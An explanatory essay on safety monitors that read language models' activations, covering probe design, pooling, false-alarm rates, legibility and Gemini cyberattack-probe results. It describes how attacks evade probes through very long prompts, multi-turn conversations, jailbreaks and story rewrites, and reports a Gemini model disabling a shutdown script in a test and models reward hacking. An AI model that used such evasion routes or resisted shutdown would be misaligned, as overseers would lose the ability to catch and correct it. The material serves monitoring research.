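# Accuracy and legibility in safety monitors that read a model's activations

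## Activation monitors, and what accuracy and legibility mean for them

An activation monitor is a safety system that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. The monitor calculates a score from some of these numbers, and a high enough score raises an alarm for misuse, deception or whatever else the operator wants to catch. The operator can have an alarm block the reply, trigger a slower and more careful check, or alert a human reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to put such monitors into its own products.

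Developers want monitors because they cannot guarantee in advance how a model will behave. Most monitors so far read text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), note that operators now commonly have a second language model review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. They also find that many of the properties such reviewers depend on are weakening in the newest models, some faster than AISI had expected. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Monitoring activations becomes more attractive as models write down less of their reasoning, because text monitors then have less to read.

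The activation monitors with the best test results are usually learned classifiers whose decision rules nobody can read. People who use one are therefore checking a model they do not understand with a monitor they do not understand either. Whether this matters, and how much, depends on what "accurate" and "understand" mean.

### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google, has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 150 million numbers. Most monitors use a small part of this, typically the vectors from one layer near the middle.

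The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect exchanges in which something serious could go wrong, such as a request for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write several kinds of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, then discarded those in which a word like "minor" or "trivial" gave the label away, because the probe could have learned to detect such words instead of the stakes. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the monitor is meant to detect is called a shortcut. They ran the remaining messages through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activation vectors at layer 31 of 80, and trained the probe on those vectors and their labels.

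In its simplest form the probe is a logistic regression, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe as the baseline approach. For one token with vector x, the score is

s = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight, and b shifts that sum up or down. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the token's vector lies along it.

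A text has many tokens and the operator needs one score, so the probe has to pool the token scores. It can average them, take the highest, or use only the last token's. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 50 tokens, each of which scores +6, while all the others score −2. The maximum is +6, but the average is −1.96, so the request barely affects it. However, taking the maximum gives a harmless text another chance to score high with every additional token. Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with linear probes on very long prompts. Averaging missed 99% of the attacks, while taking the peak of a moving average missed under 2% but flagged more than 13% of the harmless prompts. When McKenzie and colleagues used probes to judge the stakes of a conversation, which often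 depend on all of it, probes that take every token into account did best, and those that use only the last token did consistently poorly.

The pooled score then goes through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −3 becomes 0.05. During training, an optimiser adjusts w and b so that harmful examples come out near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The output is not necessarily the probability that a text is harmful. The operator sets a threshold that the output must reach to trigger an alarm, so if the threshold is 0.9, a text at 0.88 passes.

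There are simpler ways to find a direction. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. They took simple synthetic code examples with and without the behaviour, averaged each group's activations, and subtracted one average from the other (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

### Why read activations at all

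The most obvious reason to use a probe is that it adds little computation, because the model already computes its activations in order to reply. On Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe does 3,584 multiplications per token. A second language model of the same size does roughly one for each of its nine billion parameters, about 2.5 million times as many. Published estimates of the saving vary with the design. McKenzie and colleagues put it at around a million-fold, and Kramár and colleagues at more than 10,000-fold for a more elaborate probe. Savings of this size determine which monitors are feasible for a commercial service. A reviewer model as capable as the one it reviews could double the cost of every exchange, and Goodfire notes that one recent investigation at Anthropic involved 481 million transcripts.

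A model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so there is reason to be cautious about the hope that they reveal things the text does not. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a short proof that activations cannot carry information about a behaviour beyond what is already in that text and the model's own workings. A reader with unlimited ability and full knowledge of both would do just as well without the activations. Real monitors have limited ability, so the useful question is how much easier the activations make their job.

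*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the internal states from the original run. Others used the states the same model computed when it processed a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript, or the same conversation under a different system prompt. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking). Monitors using the original states scored highest in every setting, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Their advantage was notably larger on cases where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. The original computation therefore does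 contain some extra information, but on this evidence the stronger argument for probes is that they take little compute.

### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

A monitor can make two kinds of error, each measured by its own rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for monitors, defines it as FN/(TP + FN), where FN is the number of harmful cases missed and TP the number caught. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, or FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of false alarms and TN the number of harmless cases let through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares false alarms and misses to the type I and type II errors of classical statistics. The same trade-off applies, since a lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms.

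Choosing the threshold therefore means judging which error is worse. When Kramár and colleagues tuned their probes, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a missed attack two and a half times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question.

The heavy weight on ordinary traffic is reasonable when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would miss 10 harmful exchanges and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

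| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms are real, even though both rates sound excellent. A reviewer will find nothing wrong in about eleven of every twelve flagged exchanges. Halving the miss rate would raise the share of real alarms only from 8.3% to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

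Statisticians call the failure to anticipate this the base-rate fallacy. In computer security, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the point to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions, and argues that the field still had not absorbed it two decades later. The problem also affects AI tools. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, calculated from measured error rates that if 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false.

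Precision, the share of alarms that are real, therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the monitor. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict bad behaviour before it happens, reports precision as if 8% of cases were malicious. At that rate, about 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the table would be real, with no change to the monitor or its threshold.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is an even worse guide. The monitor in the table is 99.9% accurate, but a useless monitor that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the same traffic. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) argues against judging a safety predictor by accuracy alone because, when harmless records dominate, accuracy stays high however much risk the predictor misses.

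Researchers often avoid that problem by balancing their test sets, with as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but this can leave too few harmless cases to measure a low false positive rate. A balanced test of 1,000 texts has only 500 harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce half a false alarm on average. Such a test is too small to distinguish a monitor at 0.1% from one at 0.3%, although the difference in a million exchanges is 2,000 false alarms. According to Gao, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident that the false positive rate stays below 5%. For 0.1%, the same formula gives about 3,000.

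The probes of McKenzie and colleagues show that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be used alone. During development, the best probe design reached an average AUROC above 0.95 on balanced data from settings unlike its training data. In the final tests, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. At those rates, the probe would raise 43 real alarms and some 10,000 false ones on the million exchanges above. McKenzie and colleagues sensibly concluded that such a probe should not trigger action on users directly. It can serve as the first stage of a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and a more compute-intensive one examines the cases that look uncertain or suspicious, so a false alarm at the first stage only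 uses some computing time.

Gao found a starker case in a monitor that predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 in which the agent followed the instruction. At a looser threshold meant to allow 10%, monitors in the same experiment raised false alarms in 19 to 20%. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because 38 is below the minimum of 40 such cases that Gao had set for a firm conclusion. But the underlying problem is general, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while an operator uses only one, set where false alarms are rare.

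Agents complicate this further because a monitor can fire many times during one task. If a harmless task has ten steps and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. With twenty steps, it is 64%. Even at 0.1% per step, a harmless task of a hundred steps has an almost 10% chance of setting off an alarm. For a monitor in use, accuracy therefore means the share of harm it catches at a false alarm rate the operator can accept, counted per task and on the traffic it will monitor.

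### From opaque to legible

An opaque monitor is one whose decision rule a person cannot read. A legible monitor has inputs with names and a decision rule that a person can read and follow. Between the extremes there is a range, here from least to most readable:

| Monitor | How it works | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or multilayer probe | A small neural network transforms the token vectors, learns which tokens to weigh, and outputs a score | The score, and perhaps which tokens counted most |
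| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the activations | The formula, but not what its weights refer to |
| Probe on SAE features | A weighted sum of features that have descriptions | Which described features raised or lowered the score |
| Short logical rule over SAE features | A few features, each on or off, joined by AND, OR and NOT | The whole rule |
| Verbalizer | A language model trained to describe activations writes sentences about them | The sentences, but not how the verbalizer arrived at them |

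The linear probe is the monitor most likely to mislead, because it is about as simple as a classifier gets and simple models have a reputation for being interpretable. A bank's credit formula with weights for income, debt and missed payments is interpretable because a loan officer knows what each term stands for. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, and the 1,207th applies to the 1,207th number in a vector. Nobody knows what that number stands for, and it probably stands for nothing in particular. Spanioli and David (2026) write in *GATEWATCH* that the individual values in these vectors rarely correspond to recognizable concepts. Reading the probe's weights therefore doesn't explain why it raised an alarm.

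One can describe the direction as a whole. Researchers at Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that scored highest along their reward-hacking direction. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that cheated at its task by hiding information in an image. These passages are decent evidence that the direction has to do with gaming a measure, which gives a name to the probe's output but not to its 3,584 inputs.

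Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to name the inputs. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of features (16,384 in a typical case for Gemma-2-9B), only a few of which are active for any one token. It is trained to reconstruct the original vector from those few. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. To label them, researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature and write a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms", though some features never get a clear one.

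Building a probe on these features takes an extra step, which is choosing the features to use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) computed each feature's average activation in the positive and in the negative examples, and kept the features with the largest difference. They kept 16 when they wanted a probe that was easy to interpret and 128 when they wanted performance. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. According to *making linear probes interpretable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the appeal for practitioners is that they can look up the features a probe relies on and remove any that do not belong, whereas an ordinary linear probe finds a direction that works without showing why. SAE probes can take much more computation, since a full SAE encoder of this size does about 59 million multiplications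 per token and a linear probe does 3,584. A monitor that needs only four features can compute just those, with about 14,000 multiplications.

A weighted sum of many described features can still be hard to follow, so some researchers use short logical rules instead. In an example from Spanioli and David, a message counts as spam if an "offer" feature fires anywhere in it and a "personal address" feature does not fire at the end. The features need not come from an SAE. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a system that recognises small elements such as "create content" and "personal information" in the activations and lets security staff combine them into rules, for instance to detect phishing.

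Verbalizers fit awkwardly at the end of the range. Their output is the easiest to read because it is ordinary prose, but a large neural network produces it through a process as opaque as the attention probe's.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

The verbalizer is in an odd position because people use the word "interpretable" for at least four properties, and a monitor can have some without the others.

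The first property is named inputs, meaning that each quantity used in the decision has a description, as in a probe on SAE features. But Spanioli and David warn that the descriptions they rely on are machine-generated, sometimes vague and occasionally mistaken, so a person can read a rule exactly as written and still misunderstand it.

A rule is readable if a person can work out by hand, from its inputs, whether it raises an alarm. A weighted sum over thousands of SAE features has named inputs but is too long to be readable in this sense. How short a rule must be for people to use it well is an open question. Spanioli and David, whose rules average fewer than four features, say they have not tested whether practitioners understand these rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

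Often a reviewer only wants to know why the monitor flagged a particular exchange. The explanation might be a highlighted passage, the features that fired, or a sentence from a verbalizer. None of these requires anyone to know the monitor's general rule, and they can be added to an opaque monitor.

A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the decision. Suppose a monitor fires because the word "password" appears, and a verbalizer generates the explanation that the user is planning a phishing attack. This explanation is unfaithful, even though it is clear and plausible and may be right about the user. A short logical rule has an advantage in faithfulness because the rule a person reads is the one that raises the alarm.

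That advantage applies only to the monitor. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, teaching material on interpretability methods, gives the example of a linear probe that reads negative sentiment in the sentence "This movie was terrible" from layer 8 of a model. The probe's success proves that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it when writing its reply. Testing that requires intervening on the activations and seeing what changes. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the monitor's decision but wrong about the model.

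"Black box" is similarly ambiguous. In ordinary speech, it means a device whose workings nobody can follow, but in AI safety research it usually describes what a method has access to. Lindsey uses "black-box" for methods that read a model's outputs and written reasoning, and "white-box" for methods that inspect its activations. McKenzie and colleagues also call their probes white-box, and they call the text classifiers used for comparison black-box. By that usage, an attention probe with thousands of unnamed weights is a white-box monitor, even though no one can say how it reaches its output. "Opaque" and "legible" avoid this ambiguity because they describe only the monitor's own rule.

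People disagree about how much legibility should count when the most accurate monitor available is opaque. Some think an opaque monitor is acceptable as long as it performs well in tests that resemble its actual use. Others think people must be able to read a monitor's rule, because tests never cover every situation the monitor will encounter. A third group thinks operators should keep the opaque detector for its accuracy and pair it with a separate system that explains its alarms in terms a person can read.

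## The case for an opaque monitor that tests well

Some researchers think operators should judge a monitor by how much harm it catches, since that is why they install it. Suppose an attention probe misses 9% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a short logical rule that anyone can read misses 15% at the same false positive rate. Out of 10,000 such requests, the readable rule lets through 600 more. A reviewer might be able to explain each of those misses afterwards, but the attackers would already have received help.

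People who hold this view object to requiring that a monitor be legible regardless of how well it tests. They accept that legibility can be useful. If reading a monitor's rule helps its developers fix errors, the repaired monitor should miss less, and a test can show that. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read from the start.

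### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque systems in medicine against critics who wanted doctors to avoid AI whose diagnoses cannot be explained. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They had also used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism was still uncertain. Doctors prescribed both drugs because patients improved. Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry its load because they know most of the causes involved and can calculate their effects. Medicine has far less of this knowledge, so London thinks careful testing should count for more there than explanation.

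Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. A monitor that seems sensible can fail too. A rule that flags any message naming both a company and a software vulnerability is easy to understand, but an operator has to test it to learn how many attacks it misses.

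Critics of opaque medical AI often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive, so using the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. The researchers who reported this preferred a less accurate model whose weight on asthma they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that the remedy is to validate a system for the exact decision it will support. The reply is fair, but it depends on somebody noticing, before patients come to harm, that the risk under standard care differs from the risk of going home.

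London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", but does not think one good test score is enough to justify using an opaque one. In London's view, regulators should limit each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate. Developers should test it on several datasets, look for conditions under which its accuracy breaks down, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it after release. Anyone who shares London's objection to that preference has to take these conditions seriously.

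Few monitors have met a standard like that. A drug trial measures what happens to real patients, whereas developers often test monitors on synthetic attacks and measure agreement with labels. Attackers can also reword a request until it gets past a monitor, a problem that a system for diagnosing broken bones doesn't face. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was built on, so each new model needs a new probe and new tests, while a drug stays the same from year to year. How much the analogy supports an opaque monitor therefore depends on how well the monitor has been tested.

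### Method minimalism

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position for research on language models. It announced that it was giving up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of work it could check against concrete tasks. One of its principles, method minimalism, is to try the simplest methods first, including those that only read text, and to turn to complicated ones when the simple ones fail.

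Disappointing results with SAEs were part of the reason. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would be more robust than an ordinary probe and so do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The team still thinks SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

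An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the team applies the principle. The model was solving maths problems in a test environment that contained a script for shutting it down, and it sometimes disabled the script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like resistance to human control. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise the problems or the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

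Method minimalism favours the simplest method that works, whether or not it is legible. The team also warns that a test can reward the wrong thing. In its example, a lie detector that fires only on explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

### Testing probes on cyberattack requests

Several members of the same team worked on the Gemini probes, the most detailed published attempt to choose a monitor for a commercial service by testing alone. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. One harmless test prompt, for instance, is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

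The attacks included short requests, conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. But Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on only 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Long prompts produce so many activations that including them made training 22 times as expensive. A probe that learned from short texts and still worked on long ones would avoid that expense.

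They took some care to make the tests hard. They set thresholds using harmless short prompts unrelated to coding, then ran the final test with harmless short prompts that were all about coding. They also discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request had appeared in the short training data, so a probe could not do well on the rest by matching requests from its training.

To set thresholds and compare classifiers, they used a weighted average of the error rates on the different datasets:

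weighted error = Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weighted error averages the false positive rate on harmless datasets and the miss rate on attack datasets, with weights of 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for harmless questions about cybersecurity. Because ordinary traffic dominates the average and usable probes rarely flag it, the weighted error can be small even when a probe misses many attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has a weighted error of 2.64%, but it misses over 40% of one kind of attack.

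### Four ways to pool a text

The probes differ mainly in how they turn many token scores into one. The mean linear probe gives every one of the n tokens the same influence:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b

The other designs first pass each token's activation vector xⱼ through a small neural network, which has two layers of 100 units and produces a shorter vector yⱼ. They then apply one or more "heads", each with two learned vectors, q and v. The product v·yⱼ is the token's score, and q·yⱼ determines how much that score counts. An attention probe with one head computes a weighted average over the whole text:

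s = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive and lets a few tokens count far more than the rest, but in a long enough text the rest can still outweigh them. In the earlier example, 50 harmful tokens score +6 and all the others score −2. Suppose each harmful token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one (e⁵, from a difference of 5 in q·yⱼ). In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones carry 89% of the weight and the result is about +5.1. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same 50 carry 0.7% of the weight and the result is about −1.9, so the same probe no longer flags the same request.

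MultiMax drops the average. Each head takes the highest score it finds anywhere in the text:

s = maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

In the example, the result is +6 at either length. The name comes from using several heads, each of which can pick a different token, and adding their results. Like any maximum, this method has a greater risk of false alarms on long texts.

The rolling-means probe is a compromise. It computes the attention average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

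s = maxₜ [ Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) ], with j running from t−9 to t

Ten harmful tokens in a row still give +6, however long the prompt is. If the ten tokens count equally, one stray +6 among nine scores of −2 gives an average of −1.2, so it no longer raises an alarm by itself.

The calculation is also quick. While the model reads or writes, the probe needs to store only the scores of the last ten tokens and the highest average so far, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

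### What the tests found

The table gives the results for the main designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the same requests.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
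| MultiMax probe | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-means probe (selected) | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

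The designs differ much more on long prompts than on short ones. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks and the rolling-means probe missed 3.03%, although neither was trained on long prompts. MultiMax missed almost none, but it flagged nearly 8% of the long harmless prompts, far too many for a commercial service. Training the attention probe on long prompts largely corrected its errors on them, but required extra resources that Kramár and colleagues had hoped to save.

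AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Kramár and colleagues gave it a basic attention probe to improve, and it tried about 2,500 designs. Early on, it arrived at MultiMax, which it had not been given. The final design combines the highest and lowest values that each attention head computes across a text and scales them with learned gates. Some late programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and similar ideas, which the researchers attributed to a prompt asking for crazy suggestions. Both in how it was made and in how it works, the final probe is very far from a monitor that somebody designed to be understood.

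The results don't clearly show that the search found a better monitor. The AlphaEvolve probe's weighted error of 2.53% is slightly lower than the rolling-means probe's 2.64%, but training involves some randomness. Kramár and colleagues train each design 100 times and keep the version that does best on validation data. When they simulated repeating this whole procedure, the rolling-means probe did better 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve had also used some long prompts to score its candidates, so its probe's result on long attacks is a weaker test of generalisation. By the standard of method minimalism, there is little reason to prefer the more complicated design.

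Kramár and colleagues' main table does not support their claim that a version of the rolling-attention probe outperforms all the language models they compared it with. That version has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beats only the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which has an error of 3.71%.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting probes missed too many. With the original weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. Flash is better than the probe at catching multi-turn attacks, but it flags 14% of the short harmless questions about cybersecurity, twice as many as the probe does. An operator who worried more about false alarms could reasonably prefer the probe. The results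 show that a probe can come close to a good language model on this task at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### A cascade that defers the hard cases

An operator can use both the probe and the language model. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, the probe scores every prompt. A prompt that scores below a lower threshold passes, one that scores above an upper threshold raises an alarm, and one in between goes to the language model for a decision.

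To find the best thresholds, they started with a hypothetical system that sent every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe take over the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, at each step choosing the change that added the least error per call avoided. Some of these changes reduced the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong. For the same reason, sending more prompts to the language model improved the results up to a point, then made them worse.

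The best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either had alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the paper gives the share as 3% in one passage. If those prompts are of typical length, sending 8% costs about a twelfth as much as having Flash read everything, and the probe adds almost nothing. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate favored Pro by leaving out its reasoning tokens. Most of the differences between combinations were within the margin of error, so the exact shares matter less than the general result.

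A cascade makes an opaque first stage's false alarms easier to accept, but not its misses. An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model.

### How much legibility the gain cost

In the Gemini results, a complicated probe did much better than a linear one, but this is not a clear case of trading legibility for accuracy. The linear probe was not legible to begin with, and much of the gain came from pooling, the easiest part of the design to understand. The attention probe and the rolling-means probe have the same small network and the same kinds of learned vectors. The attention probe averages over the whole prompt, while the rolling-means probe averages over ten tokens at a time, and this change accounts for the drop in long-context misses from 87.88% to 3.03%. A reviewer can understand the rule "raise an alarm if any ten tokens in a row score high enough"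 and use it to find where in a million tokens to look.

Pooling explains only part of the selected probe's advantage. The linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average also caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe. The small network and the learned attention weights therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false alarms. On a public dataset of moral judgements, an attention probe with the small network reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for an earlier attention probe. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the network may explain the improvement.

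The experiments did not combine the better pooling with named inputs, such as SAE features, so they don't show how much accuracy a legible monitor would have lost. They do show that a fair comparison must give both monitors the same pooling, since otherwise a difference caused by averaging could be mistaken for accuracy lost to legibility.

### When the tests do not resemble use

This evidence supports an opaque monitor only if the tests resemble the inputs it will receive in use. The Gemini experiments show how easily tests can fail to do so. A developer who tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have found that it missed about 10% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic, and could reasonably have deployed it. An attacker could then have evaded it nearly nine times in ten by pasting the same kind of request into a large body of code. Kramár and colleagues avoided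 this mistake because they knew that people send Gemini very long prompts, so they built a test with such prompts.

Their selected probe still had trouble with attacks that unfolded over several turns, which made up about 1% of its training data. It missed 26.25% of them, compared with 8.58% of short attacks. They also altered the short attacks using a list of known jailbreaks, which are ways of rewording or adding to a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. The selected probe missed only 2.41% of these altered attacks, compared with 8.74% for Flash and 70.48% for the mean linear probe.

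The selected probe did much worse on new attacks. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each short attack into a story in which the request seemed natural. To exclude stories that had made the request harmless, they counted an attack only if the model's answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training had given to the original request. The probe missed 42.46% of these attacks and Flash missed 20.65%.

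In early experiments, Kramár and colleagues gave the attacking model ten turns to learn from its failures, and this worked no better than ten fresh attempts. An attacker may therefore need patience more than knowledge of the monitor. They conclude that detection in this area is far from robust to adversaries, though they did not test probes that read every layer, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does.

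The same weakness appears with other models and other kinds of attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when tested the usual way, on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

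The likely reason is that a probe can learn which dataset an example came from instead of what the example asks for. Many of the datasets contain only malicious examples or only harmless ones, so anything typical of a dataset, such as the layout of an email, also predicts the label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify each prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset, did not close the gap.

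This finding counts against trusting the usual test scores, but it is not clearly an argument for legible monitors. When Fomin built the probe on SAE features instead, its AUROC on datasets left out of training was 0.838, lower than the ordinary probe's. The ordinary probes also beat several text-based safety classifiers at detecting attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs, at the same false positive rate on harmless prompts. A defender of opaque monitors can therefore accept the finding and argue that monitors need harder tests.

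That reply has some support from *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), which used the harder test to look for a better probe. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They took the activations at the end of the instruction, then removed the instruction so that the model's reply stayed the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUROC on datasets left out of training by 0.038. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 0.036. Added instructions also improved attention and MultiMax probes like those in the Gemini work. Across three models and several ways of pooling, 110 of 120 combinations beat the same probe without an added instruction.

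Meaningless labels worked almost as well as meaningful ones, which would have been hard to predict from first principles. David and Fomin offer a partial explanation: on one model, the instruction made malicious prompts from different sources look more alike in the activations. But they do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and they recommend the change because it helped on data the probe had never seen. They also found that small differences in wording can make detection worse. An instruction that asked Llama to read the message carefully improved detection on two datasets but cut the AUROC on a third from 0.83 to 0.63, so an operator would have to test each instruction on each kind of traffic.

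Harder tests of this kind need realistic examples of the harm from several independent sources. Developers can collect these for cyberattack requests and jailbreaks, because people attempt both all the time. But developers have almost no labelled examples of a model deceiving its users of its own accord, so they have little data to hold out from training for testing a deception monitor.

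## The case for a monitor whose rule can be read

Developers with few realistic examples of a harm cannot learn much by testing a monitor for it, but they can still look for mistakes in the monitor's rule if they can read it. The best-known argument for insisting on readable rules is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin was writing about courts, banks and hospitals, where a model's inputs are things like a person's age or debts, so parts of the argument may not apply to activations.

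### Rudin's argument

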